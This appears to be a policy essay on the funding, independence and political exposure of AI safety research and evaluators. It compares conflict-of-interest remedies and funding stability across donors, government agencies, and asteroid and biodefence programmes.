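- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above the company's short-term interests. The letter stated that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

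The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential information. But if the company won't explain what the person did wrong, colleagues who deal with outside evaluators won't know which conversations could get them dismissed, and some may say less.

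California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers with the power to deal with it. This protection does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

Three weeks after the dismissals, METR and Redwood published a critical assessment of how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. OpenAI had given one researcher from each organisation unusually deep access for three weeks. This shows that OpenAI was still willing to let outsiders publish unwelcome findings. However, the assessment covered the system as it stood in July, so it does not show whether OpenAI will give such access again.

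### Political pressure on the American center

Government evaluators depend on the goodwill of politicians, though not on company money. The US AI center, CAISI, had stopped publishing its reports on AI models by August 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials later asked the center to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. ABC News reported that the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

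Critics worry that the government could change or suppress the center's findings to please AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and the added attention and money might make interference easier to accept. The center's reports may have stopped for reasons other than interference, such as staff departures or the turnover of directors. But outsiders cannot distinguish political pressure from ordinary disorganisation when a testing body stops publishing without explanation.

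Other public bodies have criticised the government that pays them. NASA's inspector general published a detailed report on the failings of the agency's asteroid programme, and the Government Accountability Office found that the president had broken budget law. Both have legal protections that CAISI lacks. The head of the GAO serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot remove them without Congress. NASA's inspector general has less protection, because the president can dismiss them after notifying Congress.

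A law could give CAISI's director a fixed term and require the center to publish its reports by a deadline, with dangerous details in a secret annex. These changes would cost almost nothing, and the center would have to explain any report it withheld.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several funders | Fear of losing one large grant | Funders may hold the same shares | METR |
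| Selling shares or using a blind trust | A donor's personal interest in one company | Personal ties and shared opinions | Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer is a partial version |
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts | The conflict itself | Coefficient Giving's staff lists |
| Deciders without shares | Financial pressure on executives and directors | Who chooses the deciders | Anthropic's trustees |
| Random assignment and a common pool | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Companies' control of access | Gujarat |
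| Guaranteed access and publication | Fear of losing access after criticism | Who pays for the work | The EU's power to test models |

Having several funders works best when no single one could close the organisation by withdrawing. Many of Coefficient's grantees want less than half their income to come from any one source, which would leave them enough to keep most staff while they looked for new money. This would work better still if the rest came from donors without AI shares or from a government.

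In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are. This does little good at first if the trust starts with a single large stake, because the owner knows what went in. The trustee would have to sell the Anthropic shares and buy something else. The donor might then miss a further rise in the share price, and charities might receive less. A donor who funds Anthropic's critics should be willing to bear some of that cost.

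Every funder and evaluator could adopt disclosure now with little effort. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists each donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Readers can take these donations into account, but they cannot work out how the research would have differed with another donor. The Cochrane results are a reason for caution, because a reader who knows who paid for a drug trial may still be unable to find anything wrong with it.

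AI companies have tried giving authority to people without a financial stake. Anthropic's five trustees can appoint four of its seven directors, though the founders helped choose the first trustees. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit foundation can stop the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the commercial board, but many of the foundation's other directors do (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The chief executive or somebody he designates still makes ordinary release decisions. Neither Anthropic's trustees nor OpenAI's committee has yet publicly blocked a valuable model.

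Random assignment has the strongest evidence behind it. To copy Gujarat, a government would have to set up a common pool, assign an evaluator to each new model at random and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. It would also need enough qualified evaluators that a company could not predict which one it would get. Only a few organisations can do the work, so it might be better to start by having a public body choose the evaluator, set the fee and rotate companies among the evaluators.

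The common pool would fail if companies could still refuse access. A Gujarat auditor could enter the plant because the law required an audit, whereas METR needs permission to see an unreleased model. A law could require developers to admit an accredited evaluator and let it publish its conclusions, even if the company objects. The company could ask for time to fix a dangerous fault or for trade secrets to be removed, but someone else should decide on those requests. METR's experience suggests that some companies would accept such terms voluntarily, so the law would matter most when a company refuses or an evaluator's findings are worse than anyone expected.

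## Stability of funding from year to year

Researchers can lose their jobs when a funder's money stops, even if that funder lets them publish what they like. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a budget divided by its mean, helps to compare how steady different sources are. A coefficient of 0.1 means that the budget in a typical year is roughly 10 per cent above or below its average.

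The correlation coefficient measures how closely funding moves with something else, such as a share price. It is 1 if the two always rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one always falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship.

An organisation with several funders has a steadier income when their giving is less correlated. Suppose two donors each supply half of its income, and each donor's giving has a coefficient of variation of 0.5. The coefficient for its total income is also 0.5 if the correlation between them is 1, but falls to about 0.35 if the correlation is 0, because one donor's bad year then often coincides with an ordinary or good year for the other.

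### How much budgets vary

| Series | Years | Average per year | Coefficient of variation | Largest yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA planetary defence | Fiscal 2010–19 | $47.8m | 0.88 | 1% |
| BARDA research and development | Fiscal 2022–26 | $955m | 0.12 | None |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments | 2024–26 | $506m | 0.71 | None |

NASA's planetary defence budget has the highest coefficient of variation, mainly because it grew from $5.8 million to $157 million. It fell only once, by $500,000. The coefficient rises with growth as well as cuts, so annual budgets of $50 million, $100 million and $150 million give 0.41, as do budgets of $150 million, $50 million and $100 million. Only the second sequence would force a laboratory to dismiss staff, so the table also gives the largest fall.

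The NASA figures come from Dreier, whose 2020 figure was a proposal. Planetary defence rose from 0.03 to 0.73 per cent of NASA's total budget over the decade, so its funding did not just follow the total. Later figures are harder to use. NASA (2024) put planetary defence at $250.7 million for fiscal 2024 in a spending plan, but a year later NASA gave $296.7 million for the same year and left 2025 blank. The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* notes that the newest request also omits what NASA spent in the last completed year, which earlier requests had always reported.

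The comparable figures for BARDA, the American biodefence agency, cover five years. Its research budget was $745 million in fiscal 2022, according to *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025) by the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group. It reached $1.05 billion in 2026, according to the *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that contains BARDA. BARDA scores 0.12 over this period. A shorter series leaves less time for growth, but NASA still scores 0.55 over its last five years.

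Adding Project BioShield and pandemic influenza work raises BARDA's 2025 total to $2.15 billion, the amount in ASPR's *PHEMCE Multiyear Budget* (2026). Neither total includes emergency funding, such as the billions of dollars BARDA received during the Covid pandemic.

The philanthropic series is the weakest. It counts multi-year commitments rather than yearly spending, and it covers only three years, the last of which is Coefficient's own forecast. The grants in Coefficient's public database total about $46 million for 2023, but that figure uses a narrower definition, so adding it to the series would exaggerate the growth. Three points are also far too few for a useful correlation, because almost anything else that grew between 2024 and 2026 would appear correlated with them.

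Total funding can also grow while one funder's grants fall sharply. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants, which go mostly to individuals and small projects, fell by more than three-quarters in 2025, the same year Coefficient's commitments doubled.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety's worst funding shock came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the FTX Future Fund that February with a small team of grantmakers. They aimed to give away at least $100 million in the first year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By the end of June they had committed about $132 million. Roughly $32 million of the grants listed by August went to AI safety projects, though the fund may not have paid all of that.

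The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some researchers had already hired people or left jobs because they had been promised a grant.

Charities could also have to repay grants they had already received, even if they had spent the money. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company recover some payments made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, and some gifts from the previous two years or longer. The Alignment Research Center, which later tested GPT-4, chose to return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a group of charities in Britain and the United States, agreed in 2023 to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

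Other funders reacted within weeks. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields while it worked out how much it could afford. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered faster funding through its Speculation Grants. It gave roughly $30 million to AI safety in 2023, about as much as the Future Fund had in its few months of operation.

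In that limited sense, other funders filled the gap in about a year, though the money did not necessarily go to the same people. Nobody immediately replaced the much larger sums that the Future Fund had hoped to give. Coefficient's AI safety commitments did not pass $300 million a year until 2025.

FTX also owned a stake in Anthropic, which it had bought for $500 million. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, but the proceeds went to creditors. The stake did not help grantees who needed to pay salaries in December 2022.

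The head of an animal charity told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. The lesson has had limited effect in AI safety, which still depends heavily on Coefficient.

### Giving that depends on Anthropic's share price

FTX collapsed because of fraud, but a fall in the value of an honest company can also reduce its owners' giving, as the first days of trading in Anthropic shares showed. The table uses the prices that Canelakes reported and the 846.8 million shares held by the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, the company's charitable subsidiary.

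| Price | Dollars per share | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November 2026 | 83.00 | $70.3 billion |
| Close on first day of trading, 19 November | 97.17 | $82.3 billion |
| Close on 23 November | 87.64 | $74.2 billion |
| Half the offer price (hypothetical) | 41.50 | $35.1 billion |

As long as the fund holds the same shares and nothing else, its value has a correlation of exactly 1 with Anthropic's share price. Each $1 rise or fall in the price adds or removes $847 million. On 20 November the price fell to $88.91 and the fund lost $7 billion in one day, about seven times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

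A diversified fund would have done better the following Monday, when the Nasdaq index rose by roughly 6 per cent and Anthropic's shares fell by 1.4 per cent. But the Public Benefit Fund could not easily diversify at once. It holds 86 per cent as many shares as Anthropic sold in its public offering, and selling them all quickly would probably drive the price down.

The same uncertainty affects employees' gifts. The fund, the shares pledged by staff and the company's match were together worth about $156 billion when the share price was about $95. By 23 November, according to Canelakes, the same shares were worth about $144 billion. No charity had to cancel anything, because the lost $12 billion had not been available to spend, but a charity that hired staff in expectation of the higher figure would have been taking a risk.

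The lock-up, which normally bars employees from selling their shares for 180 days, prolongs the uncertainty. If the price halves during that time, an employee who meant to give $1 million will have $500,000 to give.

Donor-advised funds have no payout deadline, so money can sit in them for years before it reaches grantees. They could also make giving steadier if the donor sells the shares soon after the lock-up ends, moves the proceeds into less volatile investments, and saves some of the money for years when other donors cut back. Nothing requires donors to do this, and some will be tempted to keep the shares, hoping the price will rise.

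Older philanthropic money is also exposed to falls in the stock market. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen sharply, Open Philanthropy cut its planned giving to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from a tentative $500 million to $350 million. Coefficient's Facebook fortune is exposed to AI too, because Meta, Facebook's parent company, now spends heavily on it. A general collapse in AI valuations would therefore probably hurt both Coefficient and the new Anthropic donors.

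The expected growth in giving depends on the same valuations. In September, Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, had projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic has since gone public.

### Plentiful money in a boom

There is a case for linking safety funding to AI companies' fortunes. When these companies thrive, they can buy more chips and build more powerful models, which gives outside researchers more to test. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran showed more generally that a charity may do more good by investing in companies whose activities it opposes, because it then has the most money when those companies are doing the most harm.

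However, a share price reflects expected profit, which is only loosely related to danger. If customers lost interest in AI, companies might cut back on new models, and less safety funding might be enough. If the price fell because a cheaper competitor had appeared, more companies would be building powerful models while donors' wealth shrank. Anthropic might then also come under pressure to cut its own safety team, so outside grants and in-house spending could fall together.

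The worst case would be an accident in which an AI system caused serious harm. Investors might sell AI shares just as governments and the public wanted urgent investigations. Donors who depended on those shares would then have less to give, even though the models already in use would be no safer.

A boom also raises nonprofits' costs. When investors are optimistic, AI companies can offer researchers shares and higher salaries, so nonprofits must pay more to keep their staff. If a nonprofit's grants rise by 30 per cent and its cost per researcher rises by 20 per cent, it can employ only about 8 per cent more researchers.

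The link between AI safety funding and share prices is useful mainly when prices rise because AI is becoming more powerful. It is harmful when prices fall for other reasons, because funding then falls while the danger remains. Asteroid funding has no such link, since the chance of an impact does not depend on the profits of any company that pays for the search.

### Swings in public budgets

Government programmes face different interruptions. Congress provided $142 million for NEO Surveyor, NASA's asteroid-hunting telescope, in fiscal 2022, but NASA kept the project from spending most of it, according to the Alliance for Space Development's *Funding for NEO Surveyor*. The project had planned on $170 million for 2023, but the White House requested $39.9 million, about three-quarters less.

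A lack of money forced NASA to revise its plan for the NEO Surveyor telescope, which delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, the NASA Office of Inspector General found. A project that slows down has to pay engineers and keep facilities open for longer, so spending less in one year can raise the total cost. The inspector general recommended that NASA commit to stable funding for the telescope.

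NASA's 2026 request projected another swing in planetary defence funding, from $346.3 million in fiscal 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028, a fall of 77 per cent. The fall is due to the telescope, which should be nearly finished by then. Funding for all other planetary defence work would rise slightly, from $40.8 million to $43.9 million. But NASA has no agreed long-range plan for what should follow the telescope, and the auditors warned that this could make it harder to win support for new missions.

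BARDA's annual totals do not show its cancelled vaccine projects. Congress gave it $1.015 billion for research in both 2024 and 2025. But in August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced that BARDA would wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. A company that had planned around one of the cancelled contracts lost its funding even though BARDA's total had not changed. Kennedy argued that these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections, while many vaccine scientists objected that they were the quickest to adapt to a new virus.

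The White House has also proposed deep cuts that Congress has so far resisted. For fiscal 2026, it requested $2.83 billion for BARDA's parent agency, ASPR, and Congress provided $3.69 billion. For 2027, the White House wants to cut BARDA's research budget by 28 per cent on a comparable basis, according to ASPR. Even if Congress provides the higher amount, programme managers may have spent months preparing for the lower one and delayed new contracts.

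The White House requested $3.9 billion for NASA science in fiscal 2026, and Congress enacted $7.25 billion, The Planetary Society reported. The House Science Committee Democrats' *NASA Implementation of FY26 PBR* (2026) accuses the agency of acting in 2025 on the lower request instead of following the law. NASA's leaders denied this, and the report comes from one party's staff. If the accusation is right, a budget proposal can disrupt work even when Congress rejects it.

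Congress eventually provided $1.015 billion for BARDA's research in fiscal 2024. Until then, a stopgap law held the budget at $950 million, as ASPR's earlier budget request shows. NASA spent all of fiscal 2025 under a stopgap law. Federal funding then lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and NASA sent most of its staff home for those 43 days.

Interruptions to state funding are damaging, but legislators can see a proposed cut and vote against it. If a donor's shares lose half their value, the donor can have less to give without anyone having had the chance to vote against the loss.

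### The cost of steadier money

A multi-year settlement lets a public body sign longer leases and employment contracts, but needs and prices can change during that time. If the UK AI Security Institute received £60 million in each year of its four-year settlement and its costs rose by 3 per cent annually, the money would buy about 8 per cent less in the fourth year than in the first. Ministers can add money, as they did in October 2026, but a later government could also cut the settlement.

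Congress can achieve something similar by appropriating money in advance or by removing its expiry date, which makes it "no-year" money. BARDA's parent agency has $308 million a year for pandemic influenza, of which $280 million is no-year money. Officials do not have to rush to sign poor contracts with that money before the fiscal year ends. However, the money can go unspent, and legislators have fewer chances to check how well the programme is working. Congress can also take money back, as it did with part of BioShield's advance funding.

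Mandatory spending offers stronger protection because it does not need an annual appropriation. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed $20 billion in mandatory spending on biodefence over five years, including $10.54 billion for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. Congress did not adopt the proposal. Legislators are often reluctant to give up yearly control over a programme, even one they support.

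An endowment funds work from investment returns. At a payout of 4 per cent a year, it would take an endowment of $250 million to support a $10 million annual budget like that of the American AI center, and £1.5 billion to replace the British institute's planned budget. Such an endowment would protect researchers from annual votes and nervous donors, but only if it were not invested in AI shares.

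Foundations can also smooth their spending without changing what they own. Suppose the Anthropic fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, and its shares fell permanently from the offer price to half of it. Annual giving would drop at once from $3.5 billion to $1.8 billion. If the fund instead paid 5 per cent of its average value over three years, giving would fall to $2.9 billion in the first year, $2.3 billion in the second and $1.8 billion in the third. Grantees would have time to adjust, but the fund would have to sell more shares at the low price.

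A donor can reduce the risk further by selling shares early. An owner who sold at $83 would have missed the rise to $97.17 the next day, but would be safe from a fall to $41.50. For a donor who has already promised money to researchers, avoiding the fall usually matters more than catching the rise, because a grantee can lose its whole staff in a bad year but cannot necessarily hire twice as many good people in a good one.

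Grantees can also keep their own reserves. A nonprofit that spends $10 million a year and holds that amount in reserve could operate for 12 months after losing every funder, long enough to have outlasted the worst of the FTX crisis. But the $10 million would not fund research while it was held in reserve, and some donors prefer to support organisations with smaller reserves. A three-year grant gives a smaller organisation similar protection, provided the donor has set the money aside and is not relying on next year's share price to pay it.

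Saving money for later years is riskier in AI safety than in asteroid defence, because the work may be needed sooner. An endowment that pays out 4 per cent of its original value each year will have distributed only a fifth of that sum after five years. That pace is reasonable for an asteroid survey that will run for decades. A donor who expects the most dangerous AI systems to arrive within five years has good reason to spend much faster and accept a less steady budget.

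## Whether enough of the necessary work gets paid for

A steady budget can still be too small. A simple model shows why an AI company that only wants to keep its own costs down will usually spend less on safety than society would like.

### Why a company spends too little

Suppose a company spends x on safety, and a disaster would cost society L. The chance of the disaster, p(x), falls as the company spends more. The best spending level for society minimises x + p(x)·L, the spending plus the expected loss. But the company bears only a share s of the loss, so it minimises x + s·p(x)·L.

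Assume that p(x) = p0·exp(−kx), where p0 is the chance of disaster with no safety spending and k measures how quickly spending reduces it. The company stops spending when one more dollar would save it less than a dollar of expected loss, which happens at x = ln(s·k·p0·L)/k. The best amount for society is the same expression without the s. The company therefore spends ln(1/s)/k less than is best for society, provided its own best amount is above zero.

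Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening without safety spending, and each $1 billion spent halves the remaining chance. The best amount for society to spend is $3.8 billion, which cuts the chance to 0.14 per cent. A company that bears an eighth of the loss would spend only $0.8 billion, leaving a chance of 1.15 per cent. The company spends $3 billion less than is best for society, and society's expected loss is about $10 billion higher. A company that bears less than about 7 per cent of the loss would spend nothing.

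A company bears only part of the loss partly because it cannot pay out more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will take only as much care as if the harm were $30,000. Similarly, a company with $125 billion to lose would spend $0.8 billion on safety whether the disaster would cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion, although the best amount for society would rise from $3.8 billion to $7.1 billion.

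The leading AI companies have become much richer since Trout (2025) asked, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt them. He thought this plausible for many start-ups but very unlikely for giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft. Anthropic has since reported more than $120 billion in cash. If 5 per cent of Anthropic was worth $74 billion in late November 2026, the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion, but it could not raise that much for victims after a disaster had wrecked its share price.

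Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that limited assets are the main problem. The theory leaves out the future profits a company would lose by going bankrupt, and the prospect of losing them may make it more careful than its current assets alone would. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He puts more blame on the race for market share.

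A company that can afford to pay damages may also avoid paying them because nobody can prove what it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace.

A company's spending on safety also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so it can avoid paying anything by meeting the standard. Shavell shows that a negligence rule therefore gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. In the example above, a company that bears 37 per cent of the loss would spend about $2.35 billion under strict liability, but would be barely willing to spend the full $3.8 billion if a court treated that as the standard of proper care. A negligence rule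 has this effect only if somebody has worked out what proper care is, and nobody has done that for advanced AI.

### What pushes spending up

Customers give companies a good reason to prevent everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. An agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may still invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit to the agencies. The model does not cover catastrophic risks.

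Trout argues that this pressure is weak for catastrophes, because customers would hardly notice if a rare disaster became slightly rarer. He cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority. When the question also listed work on biased decisions as an example of safety research, about as many people wanted more, but fewer chose "much more". This is weak evidence that experts think work on catastrophes is the most neglected.

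Fear for the industry's reputation could lead AI companies to fund more safety work. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. An AI company has reason to fear a similar reaction to a rival's accident. But it also benefits from its rivals' caution without paying for it, so a shared reputation has its own free-rider problem.

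Staff can press for safety by threatening to leave, and the threat is credible because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. They do not always use the threat for that purpose. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned.

The possibility of new laws also gives companies a reason to be careful. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the IPO filing is mostly about what shareholders could lose. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that it contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic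 also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. A company that believes this will probably worry more about falling behind next year than about a law that may never pass.

Nobody has measured the net effect of these pressures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and the 2026 edition found little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

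### Six jobs and who would pay for them

Companies have the most reason to pay for safety research on their newest models, and less reason to study dangers that no customer has encountered yet.

Basic research is harder to fund commercially because it costs a lot before anyone knows whether it will work, and rivals can copy a published idea. Trout expects companies to keep refining established methods and to neglect more exploratory work, such as AI systems that are safe by design. That leaves donors and governments to fund it.

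A company will gladly pay for an independent test it expects to pass, but it has less reason to share what it learns from checking its systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how each firm pays the full cost of checking its AI agents' work, even though the tools and knowledge this produces help everyone. Governments and donors therefore have to fund much of the testing that serves the public.

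Emergency preparation is probably the job companies have least reason to fund. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* explains that a firm unable to pay for the damage from a disaster may prefer to spend on making the disaster less likely rather than on limiting the damage. Preventing the disaster keeps the firm in business, but much of the benefit of limiting the damage goes to the victims. Governments have a clear reason to pay, although they have often waited for a crisis first.

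Companies benefit from common standards and help to write them, but each wants standards it already meets. A government can represent the people who would suffer if the standards were too low.

Scrutiny of the companies depends mainly on donors, because a government that hopes to attract AI investment may not want to pay for it.

| Job | Who has most reason to pay | Who mainly pays now | What is left over |
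|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research on the newest models | AI companies | AI companies | Dangers customers have not met; results that companies keep secret |
| Independent testing | Governments | Governments and donors | Long, expensive tests; guaranteed access before release |
| Basic research without commercial use | Governments and donors | Donors, with some public grants | Large experiments and ideas that need many years |
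| Emergency preparation | Governments | Governments, on a small scale | Agreed warnings and tested plans for a loss of control |
| Standards | Governments and companies together | Public institutes and company associations | A measurable level of safety that a court or regulator could use |
| Scrutiny of the companies | The public, through governments or donors | Donors | Critics whose funders hold no AI shares |

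### What the published totals count

Even estimates of donor funding alone do not agree. Longterm Wiki puts all philanthropic funding of AI safety in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million, but Coefficient Giving alone reports commitments of $168 million that year. The sources probably differ in what they include and when they count a grant.

| Payer | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
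| Donors, 2024 | $110m–$130m | An outside estimate of philanthropic funding |
| Donors, 2025 | $559m | Six large funders, including some work outside AI |
| Donors, 2026 | $1.56bn–$1.97bn | Nine large funders, mostly forecasts |
| British AI Security Institute | £60m a year | Staff, computing, grants and running costs, before the October increase |
| US AI center | $10m a year | Its annual allocation |
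| AI companies | No audited total | Each company can choose its own definition |

Headcounts give only a rough idea of what the companies spend. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If 300 of them worked at the companies and each cost $1 million a year, the total would be $300 million, less than donors expect to commit in 2026. Adding computing power could multiply that several times, and counting content filters and security as safety work would raise it further. Companies therefore pay for most safety work if the definition includes filters and security, but perhaps not if it is narrower.

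These figures can't be compared directly with an agency's budget. Congress gave NASA about $338 million for planetary defence in fiscal 2026, and donors expect to commit more than four times that to AI safety. But NASA's figure covers one year, while many grants cover several. If the average grant lasts two years, the low total for 2026 pays for about $780 million of work a year. Also, $300 million of NASA's money goes to one telescope, while AI safety grants mostly pay people.

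### How much would be enough

The economist Charles Jones bases his estimate on what people would pay to avoid the danger. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than the country's yearly output per person, which Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts at $86,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones concludes that spending 5 per cent of national output a year could be justified. He compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent.

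*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) bases its conclusion on the fact that five per cent of American output, about $1.5 trillion a year, is roughly a thousand times what donors expect to commit. A commenter objected that the summary of the argument left out how much risk each dollar removes.

That objection matters a great deal. For 340 million Americans, a 1 per cent risk at Jones's values is an expected loss of $34 trillion. In the earlier model, if each $1 billion halves the remaining risk, the best total is about $15 billion, which donors would reach in seven to nine years at the 2026 rate. If halving it takes $100 billion, the best total is about $790 billion, and if it takes $100 trillion, the best total is zero. Jones's figures are a strong reason to find out what works, but they can't be used to set a budget without a reasonable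 estimate of k.

### Is money still the limit?

In 2023, *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* reported, mostly from word of mouth, that funders had more promising applications than money. In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a manager at the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, claimed that dozens of philanthropists now hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but had too few people to choose the grants.

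The manager expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Hiring one person fewer would usually leave that money unspent for another year. Coefficient had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. It had also closed one of its open calls so that staff could search for founders and help them start organisations. It still lacked good applications for several kinds of work, including specialised auditing and a credible scorecard of AI companies.

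The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced. He named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also asked why Coefficient needed so many specialists when the Survival and Flourishing Fund gets part-time recommenders to direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work.

The manager's reply showed that money was still short in places. Some groups wanted less of their income to come from Coefficient, but money from other donors was scarcer. Others could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Some were waiting for someone to look at their request. So a good organisation can lack the money for a salary even when one funder has a billion dollars.

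Researchers are scarce too. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 others. The technical group was growing by 21 per cent a year and the rest by about 30 per cent. The count relied on team pages, LinkedIn and judgement. One reader calculated from past revisions to the count that the true number could be one and a half to two times as high.

If the whole field grew by 25 per cent in 2026, it would have about 1,375 people, and the large donors' commitments would have risen from about $510,000 per person in 2025 to $1.1 million. Neither figure is a budget per researcher, because companies pay many of these people and some grants last several years. But money seems to be growing much faster than the workforce.

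Money can buy computing power, though not on the scale the companies have. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind the bill for the American AI center, told colleagues that advanced research might happen only in private at large companies. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 to put a shared national computing resource for researchers into law, Roll Call reported. The resource began as a pilot in 2024, and the vote provided no money for chips.

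### Whether bigger commitments would create the capacity

The way donors have given money may have caused any shortage of people or good proposals. Few scientists will leave a secure job for a one-year grant, and a university will not hire a professor on the basis of one. A ten-year commitment could pay for doctoral students, their supervisors and a laboratory, though the money might look excessive in the first two years and too small by the eighth.

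*We need unhobbled donors* recommends giving before the expected wave of AI wealth arrives. It argues that a dollar given in 2026 can buy things it couldn't in 2028, because political opportunities close and new organisations need time before they can use large sums. It also calls for more donors who will make quick, risky grants and support public campaigns under their own names.

Experience with other catastrophes partly supports this view. BioShield's promises to buy led to a working anthrax drug, raxibacumab, but not to a working vaccine from VaxGen. Large commitments seem most useful when somebody can already do the work on a small scale, as the best AI safety groups can. They are riskier when a donor has an idea but nobody to carry it out.

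If donors double their spending before new researchers finish their training, organisations may spend much of the increase bidding up salaries for the same staff. Grants for training, shared computing and new grantmakers would do more to prevent that than larger grants to organisations already struggling to hire.

A grant, however long, cannot replace a legal right to test unreleased models, but such a right could help existing funding achieve more. An evaluator with guaranteed access could hire staff for several years of testing without the risk that they would have no models to test.
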